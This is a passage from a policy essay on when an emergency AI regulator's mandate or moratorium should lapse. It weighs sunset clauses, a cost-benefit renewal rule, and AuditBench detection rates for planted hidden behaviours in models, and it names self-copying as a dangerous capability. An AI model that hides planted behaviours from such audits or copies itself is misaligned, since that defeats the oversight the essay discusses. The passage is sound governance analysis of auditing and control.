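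Finke notes that with a fixed expiry date, companies expecting the limits to end could spend the preceding months preparing for a sudden expansion, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby. Setting different expiry dates for different powers would reduce both problems, because no single vote would lift all the limits at once.

Some of the body's work may be worth keeping after the emergency. Companies might always need to report serious incidents, for example, or test certain models before release. If renewing the whole mandate were the only way to keep those rules, its defenders would have a good reason to renew it. A legislature can instead put the rules into ordinary law and let the exceptional powers lapse. The law should list what the regulator may do, give it a normal budget and allow companies to challenge its decisions in court. Powers such as a general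 ban on a field of research should not pass into ordinary law without a separate case for them.

Rules about specific abilities are well suited to such a certificate. Finke suggests that restrictions on an AI system's abilities, such as copying itself without help, might not need a relaxation condition because they would target the danger directly. A law requiring special safeguards for systems with such an ability would place little burden on anyone whose models lacked it. But inspectors would still have to test for the ability, and Finke accepts that nobody has defined the relevant abilities in a way that companies could not evade.

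### Deciding whether to continue for another year

No certificate can reduce the risk to zero, so somebody still has to decide how much risk justifies the mandate. A simple rule is to continue for another year if:

q × d × L > C

Here *q* is the probability that the threat is real and the body is holding it back, *d* is how much the body reduces the yearly risk of disaster in that case, *L* is the loss from a disaster, and *C* is the yearly cost of the mandate. In the ten-year example, *q* is 0.45 and *d* is 0.19, the difference between a 20% risk and a 1% risk. The mandate should continue if *L* is more than about 12 times *C*. If better evidence reduced *q* to 0.01, *L* would have to be more than about 526 times *C*.

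The table shows how far a search that finds nothing would move that threshold. It uses two detection rates from AuditBench and assumes that there are no false alarms and that failing to find a planted behaviour is like failing to find the threat.

| Evidence | q | Continue if L is greater than |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet years only | 0.45 | 12C |
| One clean search that detects 22% of faults | 0.39 | 14C |
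| One clean search that detects 58% | 0.26 | 21C |
| One clean search that detects 90% | 0.08 | 70C |
| Two independent clean searches that each detect 90% | 0.008 | 648C |

A search that performed only as well as the average one on AuditBench's hardest models would hardly affect the decision. Even one that performed as well as the best tool does on average would leave a one-in-four chance that the body was holding back a real threat.

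The rule stops being useful if *L* has no limit. Someone who regards human extinction as an infinite loss will continue the mandate at any value of *q* above zero, and no search can reduce *q* to exactly zero. Roussel and colleagues find something similar in their model of two rival countries, where a moratorium is in both countries' interest once they consider losing control of AI bad enough. They were asking whether countries would begin a moratorium, but a government that applied the same reasoning every year, with the same enormous loss, would never end one.

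### What an endless mandate could cost

Leaving out other very large losses makes this result look more compelling than it is. *C* should include salaries, compliance costs, the benefits people lose while AI development waits, and the chance that somebody permanently abuses the body's powers.

Bostrom describes several ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might build a strong control apparatus to enforce it and become more totalitarian. A brief moratorium could harden into a "permaban", or officials could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who always means to get into cold water, but never today. Repeated extensions don't require anyone to be inconsistent, because each new generation of officials may have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but he worries about an international body with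 wide discretion over timing.

Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, also accept that central control of computing power poses a major risk of authoritarian control. Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development poses a greater one, because a successful company could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is reasonable, so *C* should include only the extra risk of abuse that the mandate creates. If the mandate makes lasting tyranny less likely overall, this part of *C* is negative. But their comparison is with a race to superintelligence. As evidence accumulates that the threat has gone, the risk of tyranny from unrestricted development shrinks, while the enforcement body keeps its powers.

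Including abuse makes the rule usable again even for an enormous loss. Let *a* be the extra yearly chance of lasting abuse, and suppose that such abuse would be as bad as the disaster. When *L* is large enough to make ordinary costs trivial, it appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving:

q × d > a

With *q* at 0.45, the mandate should continue unless it adds more than an 8.6% chance of lasting abuse each year. With *q* at 0.01, the limit falls to 0.19%. If lasting tyranny were only a tenth as bad as the disaster, the limits would be ten times higher. Nobody can measure *a* precisely, but a government that asks for another year should have to give an estimate and defend it.

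Lost benefits could also be very large. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. On those figures, launching at once increases life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies:

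(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Waiting may still be better if it reduces the risk. When Bostrom adds safety progress to the model, the best wait is about nine years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and about four years if it falls by half each year. Where tests can reveal how risky a system is, he recommends using their results to decide when to launch instead of choosing a date in advance.

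His figures also give a rough stopping point for the mandate. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year, compared with 0.07% after a successful launch. If the mandate is all that prevents those longer lives, people now alive together lose about 2.4% of their potential gain with each extra year, and would lose all of it in a disaster. With *d* at 0.19, and ignoring abuse and ordinary burdens, the mandate is worth continuing only while *q* is above about 13%. A single search that finds nothing would bring *q* below that level if it detects 90% of faults, but not if it detects them at the best average rate in AuditBench.

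This stopping point depends heavily on Bostrom's assumptions. He counts only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations would think extinction far worse relative to a year's delay, and would continue the mandate at a much lower *q*. Superintelligence might also fail to cure ageing, and a narrow mandate could allow medical AI while restricting more dangerous systems. Either would make waiting less harmful. A legislature could reasonably choose a stopping point well below 13%, as long as it published the figure before the inspectors reported.
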